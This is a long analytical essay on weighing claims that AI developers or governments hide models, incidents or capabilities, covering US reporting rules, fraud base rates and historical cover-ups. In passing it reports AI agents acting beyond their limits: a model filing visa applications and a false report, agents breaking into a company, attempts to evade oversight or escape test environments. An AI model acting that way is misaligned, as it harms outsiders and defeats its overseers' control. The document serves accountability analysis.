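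The US government briefly had a similar requirement. In January 2024, developers of models that might threaten national security began giving the Commerce Department "vital information", including safety test results, before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department wouldn't name the companies that had to comply, so the public could not tell whether a given developer was reporting or what it reported. The requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

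Most claims that an American company has or is training a secret model describe something the company can legally keep from the public. To show illegal concealment, a reporter has to find an assessment that the company did not send to the state, or a false statement about the model.

### The White House calls reporting mandatory

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that coordinates AI policy ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), declared that reporting incidents to the government and repairing the damage was a national security obligation rather than voluntary. A day earlier, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

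The task force warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, according to TVN24's Polish account, *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. It demanded that Anthropic be fully open with those affected and the public, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

The statement also lacked most of the other parts of a working duty to report. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Until that process has a deadline and a legal basis, a company that reports late has defied the White House but may not have broken any law. The statement still matters for judging concealment, because after 9 October no large American developer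 can plausibly claim not to know that the federal government expects to hear about incidents.

On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST (which sets technical standards), CISA (which handles cybersecurity) and the National Security Agency (NSA), published much more precise but voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of overseeing it, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving by planting instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed.

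The federal definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company or proof of deception. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both fit it easily. It therefore covers the events people are worried about, but it carries no federal penalty. States do have penalties, but under a definition that may miss most of those events.

The voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA asks organisations to meet their legal duties first, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They should then volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, and tell the public where appropriate "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An executive at the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar that the document is written for AI developers and leaves out the organisations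 their agents hit. His company sells security services to such organisations, but the omission matters because a victim often needs the information sooner than a federal agency does.

NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guidance and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST intends to examine what organisations need to share and report about AI incidents. This work is useful, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents.

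### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would create national rules on incident reporting, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author, said the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control. That could make disclosure better or worse, depending on whether the federal trigger for disclosure is broader than those it replaces.

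After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, work that happens almost entirely inside companies. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

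The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill from the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of attempts to evade human oversight, theft of weights, and certain dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to attack critical infrastructure. It would apply to models the department had designated as potentially dangerous, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases.

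Moran's bill would cover stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, and attempts to evade oversight even if the model deceived nobody. It would also have made the Hugging Face breach much easier to classify, provided the Commerce Department had designated the models involved. The bill is not law, however, so a company can currently ignore its terms without doing anything illegal.

### Near-misses

The federal guidance defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, an agent might try to leave its test environment and be stopped only by the last safeguard. The same attempt might succeed against a slightly different safeguard, so the people who design safeguards want to know about it.

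Hoefer notes that the research organisation GovAI recommends widening reporting regimes to cover near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers voluntary channels. Its members would have to comply with any mandate, so there is reason to be wary of its preference, though it may still be right.

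Mandatory incident reports can be used as evidence against the companies that file them, because a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find this as useful as a safety researcher would. A company that has to file such reports may therefore let its lawyers remove detail, or look less hard for near-misses. American aviation partly avoids this problem by handling accidents and close calls separately. Operators must report accidents, while pilots can report close calls to a confidential, voluntary system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report.

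When reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can decline. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Commercial pressure may discourage disclosure further. A developer that publishes fifty near-misses gives its rivals' salespeople something to use against it, even if those rivals have had a hundred.

Mandatory and voluntary reporting could be combined. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, and would let companies anonymise and combine their data. A law could require every large developer to regularly give a regulator its totals for defined kinds of near-miss and the number of tests it ran, and leave detailed accounts to a protected voluntary channel. The kinds of near-miss would need careful definition, because developers run so many tests that requiring them to report every odd action would overwhelm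 the regulator.

Frank voluntary reports may well be more useful than empty compulsory ones to engineers trying to prevent the next failure. Voluntary reporting is much less useful for settling accusations of concealment, because the absence of a near-miss report proves very little when reporting is optional. A duty to report totals would at least give regulators a number to check against the company's logs.

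### What governments owe about their own programmes

Governments have exempted themselves from most of these rules. California's and New York's laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations and individuals, so a public agency that trained a frontier model wouldn't be a frontier developer under that state's law. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them.

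This also affects what private companies must disclose. If an incident occurred while a model was doing classified work for the Pentagon, its developer could argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity and that California had no right to a report. The absence of a report to the state would then be only weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

US federal law requires the executive branch to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. The public has a weaker claim to this information because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records. The officials legally entitled to hear about a secret AI programme could therefore know of it while the public does not.

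Countries are obliged to disclose even less to each other. No treaty requires a state to declare a large training run or a military AI model. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, must declare their stockpiles and admit inspectors. Countries that belong to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons, which could include ones that use AI, would be lawful, but they don't have to publish the results.

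A state that says nothing about a secret AI programme is therefore usually not breaking a duty to the public or to other states. To show concealment, an accuser needs evidence that the government lied about the programme or kept it from legislators who had a right to know.

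## Base rates from companies that hid things

A base rate (how often something happens in a stated group over a stated time) normally comes from known cases, which leave out the companies that hid something successfully. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud at large American companies goes undetected. Its figures are the best available starting point for a prior about a company.

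### Fraud that stays hidden

The estimate depends on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms. It audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients soon had to find new auditors, who were afraid of taking on another client like Enron. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for problems. Companies with other auditors received less scrutiny.

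Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that had started before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The companies committing them couldn't have known that the extra scrutiny was coming. Suppose both groups of companies had committed fraud equally often, but three times as large a share of Andersen's former clients got caught. Normal scrutiny must then miss at least two frauds in three. In general:

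share of fraud exposed in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed and 0.34 for accounts that companies later had to correct. The pooled ratio was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about a third of fraud is detected.

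Securities fraud means misleading investors through a false statement or an important omission. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later exposed. Dividing by 0.33, the share of frauds that get exposed, gives an estimate of 10% of large companies committing securities fraud in any one year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

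This method only works if Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from before the collapse and found no sign that the clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It surely didn't, so 10% is more likely to be too low than too high.

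One weakness is that the 0.33 ratio comes from accounting misconduct. When Dyck and colleagues measured the ratio for securities fraud directly, they got 0.47, which would mean that 7% of companies commit it each year. They prefer 0.33 because a new auditor would have little chance of noticing some kinds of fraud, such as price fixing. That is reasonable, but the confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about this choice. The estimate has also changed over time. In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only a quarter of fraud came to light and that one in seven large companies was committing it.

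The result depends even more on what counts as misconduct. Using the same method, Dyck and colleagues estimate that each year 2.5% of large companies severely misreport their accounts in ways auditors can detect, while 41% misstate them in some way beyond clerical error.

At 10% a year, the chance that at least one of five independent companies is committing securities fraud is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

The match with the 41% for misstated accounts is a coincidence. The interval of 7% to 14% for one company becomes 30% to 53% for at least one of the five. The probability for any one of the five, picked at random, is still 10%.

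### How far fraud resembles hiding a danger

Misleading investors about revenue is different from hiding a dangerous test result. The cases behind the 10% are allegations that companies settled out of court, and Dyck and colleagues acknowledge they can't establish intent. They removed lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, but some of the remaining companies may still have paid to get rid of a weak claim. Concealment requires intent, so its true rate could be lower than 10%.

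On the other hand, safety secrets may be easier to keep. When a company's share price drops sharply, specialist lawyers search its past statements for falsehoods because they can earn large fees from a lawsuit. Auditors also check a listed company's accounts every year. AI developers' safety claims get much less of this routine checking, so the share of hidden facts that comes to light could well be below a third. (AI companies' staff do seem unusually willing to talk to reporters, which helps.)

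Some of the frauds are closer to what people suspect of AI developers. In data that Dyck and colleagues had collected earlier, 35% of securities frauds involved failing to tell investors about an underlying breach of the law. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for instance, because it hadn't told them that much of its revenue depended on illegal price-fixing with its rival Christie's. If the share is the same among frauds that nobody exposed, which there's no way to check, about 3.5% of large companies are hiding a breach of the law from their investors in a given year.

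The figures are also two decades old. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, and Dyck and colleagues can't tell whether this reduced fraud.

### Four companies with a duty to report

Individual cases show who inside a company tends to know about a concealment and how it becomes public, but they can't supply a base rate. Uber, DuPont, Volkswagen and General Motors each hid a fact from a government agency that had a legal right to it.

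Uber hid a data breach for about a year. In November 2016 hackers told Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, by email that they had stolen user data, which turned out to include records on about 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber and had demanded information about any others. Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the email. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they signed an agreement in which they falsely claimed to have taken no data.

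A group of Uber's staff took part in this, and Sullivan told then chief executive Travis Kalanick that the hackers had signed. He didn't tell the company's top lawyer, according to Judge McKeown's appeal ruling, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). The next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, discovered that Sullivan had misled him about the breach, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. Nobody in the appeal disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC. Sullivan received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

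DuPont stayed silent for two decades about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. The US Environmental Protection Agency alleged that DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and that by 1991 it knew the chemical was in local drinking water at levels above its own guideline. Federal law requires companies to immediately report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. DuPont's scientists and managers had the results, but the agency didn't get them until 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the company's documents while suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying. DuPont settled with the agency in 2005 for $16.5 million in penalties and environmental projects, without admitting liability.

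Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that supervisors in engine development realised in 2006 that a new diesel engine couldn't meet American pollution limits and still appeal to customers. They had engineers design software that recognised an official test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Carmakers must describe such software to regulators before selling a car, but Volkswagen didn't. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by accident when they measured emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year before it confessed in September 2015.

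General Motors is harder to classify. It fitted several small cars with a weak ignition switch that a knock or a heavy key ring could turn, shutting off the engine while the car was moving and disabling the airbags. Some engineers knew early on that the switch could slip, but they treated stalling as an inconvenience because they hadn't connected it with the airbag failures. An inquiry that GM commissioned described years of missed chances to make the connection, and GM said the inquiry had found no conspiracy.

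But GM also admitted to prosecutors in 2015 that some of its staff had known since about the spring of 2012 that the faulty switch could stop airbags from deploying, and that it didn't tell the safety regulator until February 2014. The law gives carmakers five working days to report a safety defect once they have identified it. An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars exposed the history when he found that GM had strengthened the switch in later cars without changing the part number. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. GM therefore spent close to a decade failing to understand what it knew, then nearly two years concealing the danger. Counting the whole period as a cover-up would overstate GM's deceit, although the cars were dangerous throughout.

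A new boss, two sets of people working on lawsuits and a university laboratory found the information in these cases before the agencies that had a right to it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found a partly similar pattern in reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the securities regulator exposed less fraud than one might expect, while employees, journalists and industry regulators were important in exposing it. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to inside information or could earn a reward.

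Each company had also left evidence outside its control. The hackers had Uber's data, PFOA was in the water, and anyone could buy a Volkswagen or a replacement ignition switch. AI incidents sometimes leave evidence outside the company too, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's network. But if a developer measures a dangerous capability internally and never releases the model, outsiders may have nothing to find, so employees matter even more than they did in these four cases.

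### Side effects that doctors don't report

Most cases of a harm can go unreported without anyone trying to hide them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of drug side effects never reach the systems set up to collect them. The median estimate was 94%. Even for serious reactions, the median was about 95% in a group of hospital studies.

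The people who fail to report are often doctors, who usually have little to gain from hiding a side effect. They may be busy, doubt that the drug was responsible, or assume the regulator already knows. An engineer who sees an AI agent do something odd near the end of a long day is in a similar position, especially if the company has no clear rule about what to write down.

If outsiders learned that a developer had reported only 6% of unexpected events, they couldn't tell from that number alone whether it had hidden the rest or neglected to report them. Knowing which events it reported would help. A doctor who neglects to report side effects has no special reason to leave out the serious ones. If a developer reported mostly trivial events and left out the embarrassing ones, neglect would be a much less convincing explanation.

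### Which group does an AI developer belong to?

Any company belongs to many groups, and each group can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate. An insurer's estimate of a person's chance of dying this year depends on whether it treats them as a 40-year-old, a smoker or a mountaineer, and they may be all three. The insurer could look only at 40-year-old mountaineers who smoke, but there might be too few of them to give a reliable figure, and adding more details would eventually leave only the person in question.

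Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that the problem of choosing a comparison group affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He responds by treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. For someone judging an accusation of concealment, this means stating which group of companies a base rate comes from.

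Suppose a newspaper claims that a developer's latest safety report is seriously misleading. There are at least three defensible priors for that claim.

One base rate comes from AI developers themselves. A reader who counts six developers over three years (18 company-years) and regards none of the accusations against them as proven would get a raw rate of zero, which is far too confident an estimate. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary company-year with concealment and one without, which gives (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5%.

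Another base rate comes from large listed companies, which resemble frontier developers in size and in pressure from investors. Dyck and colleagues' estimate for securities fraud gives a prior of 10%.

A third base rate comes from financial reporting, where 41% of large companies misstate their accounts in a given year. A safety report is also a long technical document in which a company describes itself, and outsiders usually check it less than they check accounts, so the prior could be 41%.

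With the earlier likelihood ratio of six, the newspaper story raises the 5% to 24%, the 10% to 40% and the 41% to 81%. Three readers who each started from a different one of these base rates could therefore agree on how good the story is and still disagree about whether to believe it.

The 41% includes honest errors, so it can help estimate how likely the safety report is to be wrong, but not how likely the developer is to be hiding something. AI developers are the most similar group, but 18 company-years is very little evidence. A single proven case would raise the estimate from 5% to 10%, and the count leaves out any concealment that hasn't been discovered yet.

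A sensible starting point is therefore a 10% chance that a named developer is engaged in deliberate deception in a given year, with a range of perhaps 5% to 15%. The top of the range is Dyck and colleagues' estimate of the rate of securities fraud in 2000 and 2001, which was about 15%. They cite research suggesting that companies start more fraud in booms, such as the one the AI industry is in now, because others watch them less closely and they gain more from cheating.

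The prior for one particular incident should be lower. If a deceptive developer again has a one in four chance of having hidden that incident, a 10% chance that the developer is deceptive gives a 2.5% chance that it hid the incident. The same newspaper story would raise that to only 13%.

### Why famous cases mislead

People who suspect a cover-up tend to cite DuPont or the tobacco companies rather than a base rate. These cases are good evidence that large companies can hide dangers for years, but they are little help in estimating how often that happens, because they became famous for the concealment.

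A list of famous cover-ups omits companies that hid something and were never caught, which makes concealment look rarer than it is. It also omits companies that had nothing to hide or that reported problems promptly, which makes concealment look more common than it is. The list doesn't show which effect is larger, and adding more famous cases doesn't help because they are selected in the same way.

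The third car in the West Virginia tests was a BMW, and it mostly stayed within the legal limit. The researchers reported this alongside the Volkswagen results, but hardly anyone remembers it. Any estimate of how often carmakers cheat needs to include the BMW result.

Famous cases are also unusual examples of concealment. If ten percent of the 2,757 companies in Dyck and colleagues' comparison committed securities fraud in an average year, that would be about 276 companies. About 90 of those frauds would eventually be discovered, and most people couldn't name more than a few. The discovered frauds lasted just under two years on average, while DuPont stayed silent for twenty. Someone whose idea of concealment comes from DuPont will expect a long conspiracy and a deadly product, and may overlook a manager who withholds bad news until after a product launch.

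The same problem affects lists of warning signs. Volkswagen gave technical excuses before it confessed, so technical excuses may look suspicious. But an innocent carmaker with a faulty measuring device would also have given a technical explanation, and case histories rarely include innocent carmakers. The typology that Ezell and Bucknall drew from industries known for distorting evidence is useful for recognising what an AI developer could do, but it can't tell anyone how likely a developer is to do it. (Governments have their own famous cover-ups, and some have faced accusations that turned out to be false.)

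### What carries over to AI

Uber, DuPont, Volkswagen and GM all had specific legal duties to report. AI developers often have no such duty for an unreleased model, so the four companies' records are little reason to think that a developer that says nothing about one is breaking the law. The records are somewhat better evidence that a company will keep quiet about bad news if it can, though few people doubted this before.

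When no rule requires companies to disclose something, many honest ones probably won't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, which had not yet agreed on what developers should disclose about their models. This finding is about the whole industry, so it isn't a reason to single out one developer.

A company that can lawfully say nothing also has less reason to lie. The FTC was asking about breaches, so Sullivan needed to deceive it. Uber is therefore becoming a better precedent for AI as officials ask more questions. California's subpoena and the House Democrats' letters force OpenAI, or at least pressure it, to choose between answering, refusing and misleading. A developer that had only kept quiet about an incident could now commit a crime by concealing it from an investigator.

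Motives also depend on what the developer might be hiding. Suspicion is easiest to justify for incidents, because they can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and product delays, and admitting to one seldom brings in money. Motives for hiding training runs are more mixed, since a developer may want to keep its plans from rivals but let investors know that a better model is coming.

AI companies usually want to show off their capabilities, because investors and customers pay for progress. OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem without waiting to release the model. Anyone who accuses a company of secretly being much further ahead than it claims therefore has to explain why the company is giving up the publicity.

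A developer can have a reason to deny a capability if admitting it would disrupt the developer's work. Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and listed the protections the company would need if a model reached them. The next thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and AI that could do AI research, and crossing either would have required protection against hackers working for governments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no realistic way to achieve that in time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. He wrote that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He also felt pressure to say that Anthropic's safeguards were on track.

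Karnofsky doesn't think that the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments to come out a certain way led it to make any unreasonable decisions. He isn't a neutral witness, because he wanted to replace the old policy and the pressure was one of his reasons. But he is a senior employee and his account is awkward for Anthropic, so he probably didn't invent it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the same incentive among Anthropic's official reasons for the change, and notes that the incentive could have given people a misleading picture of the risk.

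An earlier decision suggests that Anthropic didn't always give in to this pressure. In May 2025 it turned on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky says that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so it accepted a burden it could perhaps have argued its way out of. Anthropic was able to meet those requirements, though, which apparently wasn't true of the ones attached to the next thresholds. The temptation to understate a capability should grow with the burden of the protections that admitting to it would require.

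Other developers have had similar disputes over thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model scored 49%. OpenAI classed a coding model as highly capable at hacking. By Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's rules, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said those safeguards were only meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

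Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, campaigns on these issues, and the companies dispute its interpretations. The scores and classifications were public, so these are not cases of concealment, but they show that developers are free to decide what a result means. If a company has no reliable way to measure an ability, it can't easily find that the ability is over a threshold.

Anthropic's new policy no longer commits it to pausing if it can't meet the required protections. Karnofsky argues that this makes it easier to be honest about risk, because an unwelcome finding no longer has such drastic consequences. He may be right, but the company has also promised to do less about the risks it reports. The change weakens one reason to suspect Anthropic of understating what its models can do, but it doesn't affect the reasons to hide an incident.

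Many critics think developers have the opposite bias, because they gain by making their models sound dangerous. Saying that a model could bring down a power grid makes it sound powerful, which attracts investment. Frightened legislators might also pass rules that big companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fears of extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, open models. Critics also point to OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released it nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

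If developers exaggerate, a leak about a terrifying secret model may partly be advertising, and readers should be less confident that the model is as capable as the leak suggests. But exaggeration explains vague warnings about future models better than it explains admissions of past failures. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and the publicity has brought OpenAI a subpoena and a lawsuit. Withholding GPT-2 also worked against OpenAI by giving competitors time to catch up, and caution can be sincere even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

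A company could exaggerate a capability to one audience and understate it to another. It might tell investors that a model is a breakthrough in hacking, and tell a regulator that the model is below the threshold at which its safety rules would apply. Both statements could be true if the threshold is high enough. If they can't both be true, the company has misled somebody, and an outsider with both statements can establish that without seeing the model.

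## Governments that hid programmes, and governments wrongly accused

Governments can hide more than companies can, because they can classify records, close a city to foreigners and jail people who talk. They also have rivals who gain from accusing them. The Soviet Union and Iraq each hid a real weapons programme, and each also faced an accusation that was false or that nobody has managed to support. Comparing two accusations against the same state is useful because its secrecy and its reputation were similar in both, so the main difference is the evidence. (Four famous cases can't supply a base rate, any more than DuPont's can.)

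### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military didn't even tell local health authorities what had happened, and the news leaked abroad that autumn. Soviet officials then said the victims had eaten or handled infected meat, while US officials said spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so an accident at a weapons plant would have exposed a violation.

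The early evidence was mixed. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and livestock south of the city had died of it that spring. But the city also had a military microbiology facility. In 1988 two Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, of which 79 had supposedly begun in the gut, as one would expect from contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that several American scientists who heard them found their account plausible but wanted more evidence.

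The Soviet denial had a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the government would have issued it whether or not there had been an accident. Its refusal to let independent scientists visit was slightly better evidence, although the government also kept foreigners out of many places where nothing had gone wrong. A careful observer in 1988 could reasonably have given the accident a probability anywhere between 50% and 80%. That observer would also have known to ask whether the victims had inhaled or swallowed the spores, and where they had been at the time.

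In May 1992 a newspaper quoted the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. He gave no details, and the head of a Russian disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, took a team to the city the following month. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, a list of families who had received compensation, interviews with relatives, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores.

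The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them had probably been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April and hardly ever did again that month. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes that began on 2 April at an army base inside it.

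Illness from tainted meat would not be expected to follow the wind, so this pattern was vastly more likely if the spores had escaped from the laboratory. The Soviet story was persuasive partly because sheep and cattle really had died, as anyone who checked would have found. But the same cloud of spores had apparently killed the animals too.

Meselson and colleagues showed that anthrax had escaped, but not what the facility was making. US officials had accused it of mass-producing the bacterium, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*, while officials there said they had been developing a vaccine. Other evidence established that the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) cites several senior defectors whose accounts support one another.

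### Yellow rain

In September 1981, while the Sverdlovsk case was still unresolved, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with poisons made from mould. The Laotian and Vietnamese armies were attacking the Hmong people of Laos, and Hmong refugees had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and killed people. Some refugees brought leaves with yellow spots.

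When Haig spoke, his physical evidence was one sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) report in *Yellow Rain* that army intelligence staff had thought it unwise to publish the result before another laboratory confirmed it. A State Department official advised Haig to keep the result from the press for the moment, to secure "the maximum impact".

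Anyone who suspected the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk had good reason to give the new charge a higher prior than usual. Suppose the prior was 10%, and a positive test was eight times as likely if the toxins were a weapon as if they came from ordinary mould or the laboratory had made a mistake. The posterior would be about 47%, which is easily enough to justify an urgent investigation, but Haig presented the charge as established.

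More positive results followed, including some from the blood and tissue of supposed victims, and in February 1982 US intelligence agencies called the case "thoroughly convincing". But a month earlier, a British government scientist had looked at some of the yellow material under an ordinary microscope and found that it was almost all pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined more than 50 samples and found that all of them were mainly pollen.

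US officials answered that the Soviets must have added the pollen. One described a "very clever mixture" in which the pollen helped carry the poison into people's lungs. Scientists outside the government suggested that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen grains were empty husks, as they would be after digestion, and neighbouring spots on the same leaf contained pollen from different plants. In 1984 researchers in Thailand watched bees cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes while flying almost too high to see.

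The pollen in the spots was strong evidence against a weapon, because bee droppings were certain to contain pollen and hardly anyone would have expected to find it in a weapon. No official predicted it before it was seen under a microscope. Inventing a reason for the pollen afterwards couldn't undo this, because a weapon made with bee-collected pollen is much less probable to begin with than a weapon of some kind.

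The toxin results also failed to hold up. Government laboratories in the United States and abroad tested more than 100 samples of leaves and other material and found no toxins. Supporters of the charge objected that the laboratories had tested most samples months late, and that the toxins can disappear from a leaf within a week. The objection has some force. If all the samples had decayed, a hundred negative results would be little better evidence than one. But the objection also makes Haig's own sample harder to explain, because an American official received it in March 1981 and it didn't go to Minnesota until July.

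Witness accounts also proved weaker when checked. Only five of 217 interviews included all the symptoms in Haig's report to Congress. The first interviewers had mostly sought out people who claimed to have seen attacks. When a joint State and Defense Department team questioned some of these people again, they turned out to be repeating what others had told them.

The dispute is still not fully settled. As of 2001 the US government hadn't withdrawn the charge, according to Tucker, who considers it an open question whether anyone used toxin weapons in Laos and Cambodia. He also suggests that Vietnam and its Laotian allies may have used an unidentified chemical instead. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed declassified records and found that they strongly, though not definitively, supported the use of chemical or biological weapons. Meselson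 and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, call the allegation discredited. They are almost certainly right about the claim that the yellow spots were a Soviet toxin weapon. The broader claim that a chemical was used against the Hmong is still open, because showing that the spots were bee droppings doesn't rule out the use of something else, such as tear gas.

The Sverdlovsk case against the Soviet Union got stronger as investigators got closer to the victims and the site, while the yellow rain case got weaker with almost every improvement in testing. People judging a new accusation rarely have a map of the victims or a hundred laboratory results, but they can often see whether the case gets stronger or weaker as the checks improve.

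### Iraq's hidden biological weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and give them up under inspection. Iraq told the inspectors that its biological work had been small and defensive. Observers had reason to doubt this from the start, because Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and in 1991 inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme far more advanced than foreign governments had realised.

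The best specific evidence came from purchase records. In 1988 Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. It said this was for hospitals, but they used only about 200 kilograms a year. By early 1995 inspectors couldn't find about 17 tonnes of it. A health ministry might order too much by mistake, but it is very unlikely to order almost 200 years' supply. Anyone who knew these figures should have been at least 90% sure that Iraq was hiding a weapons programme.

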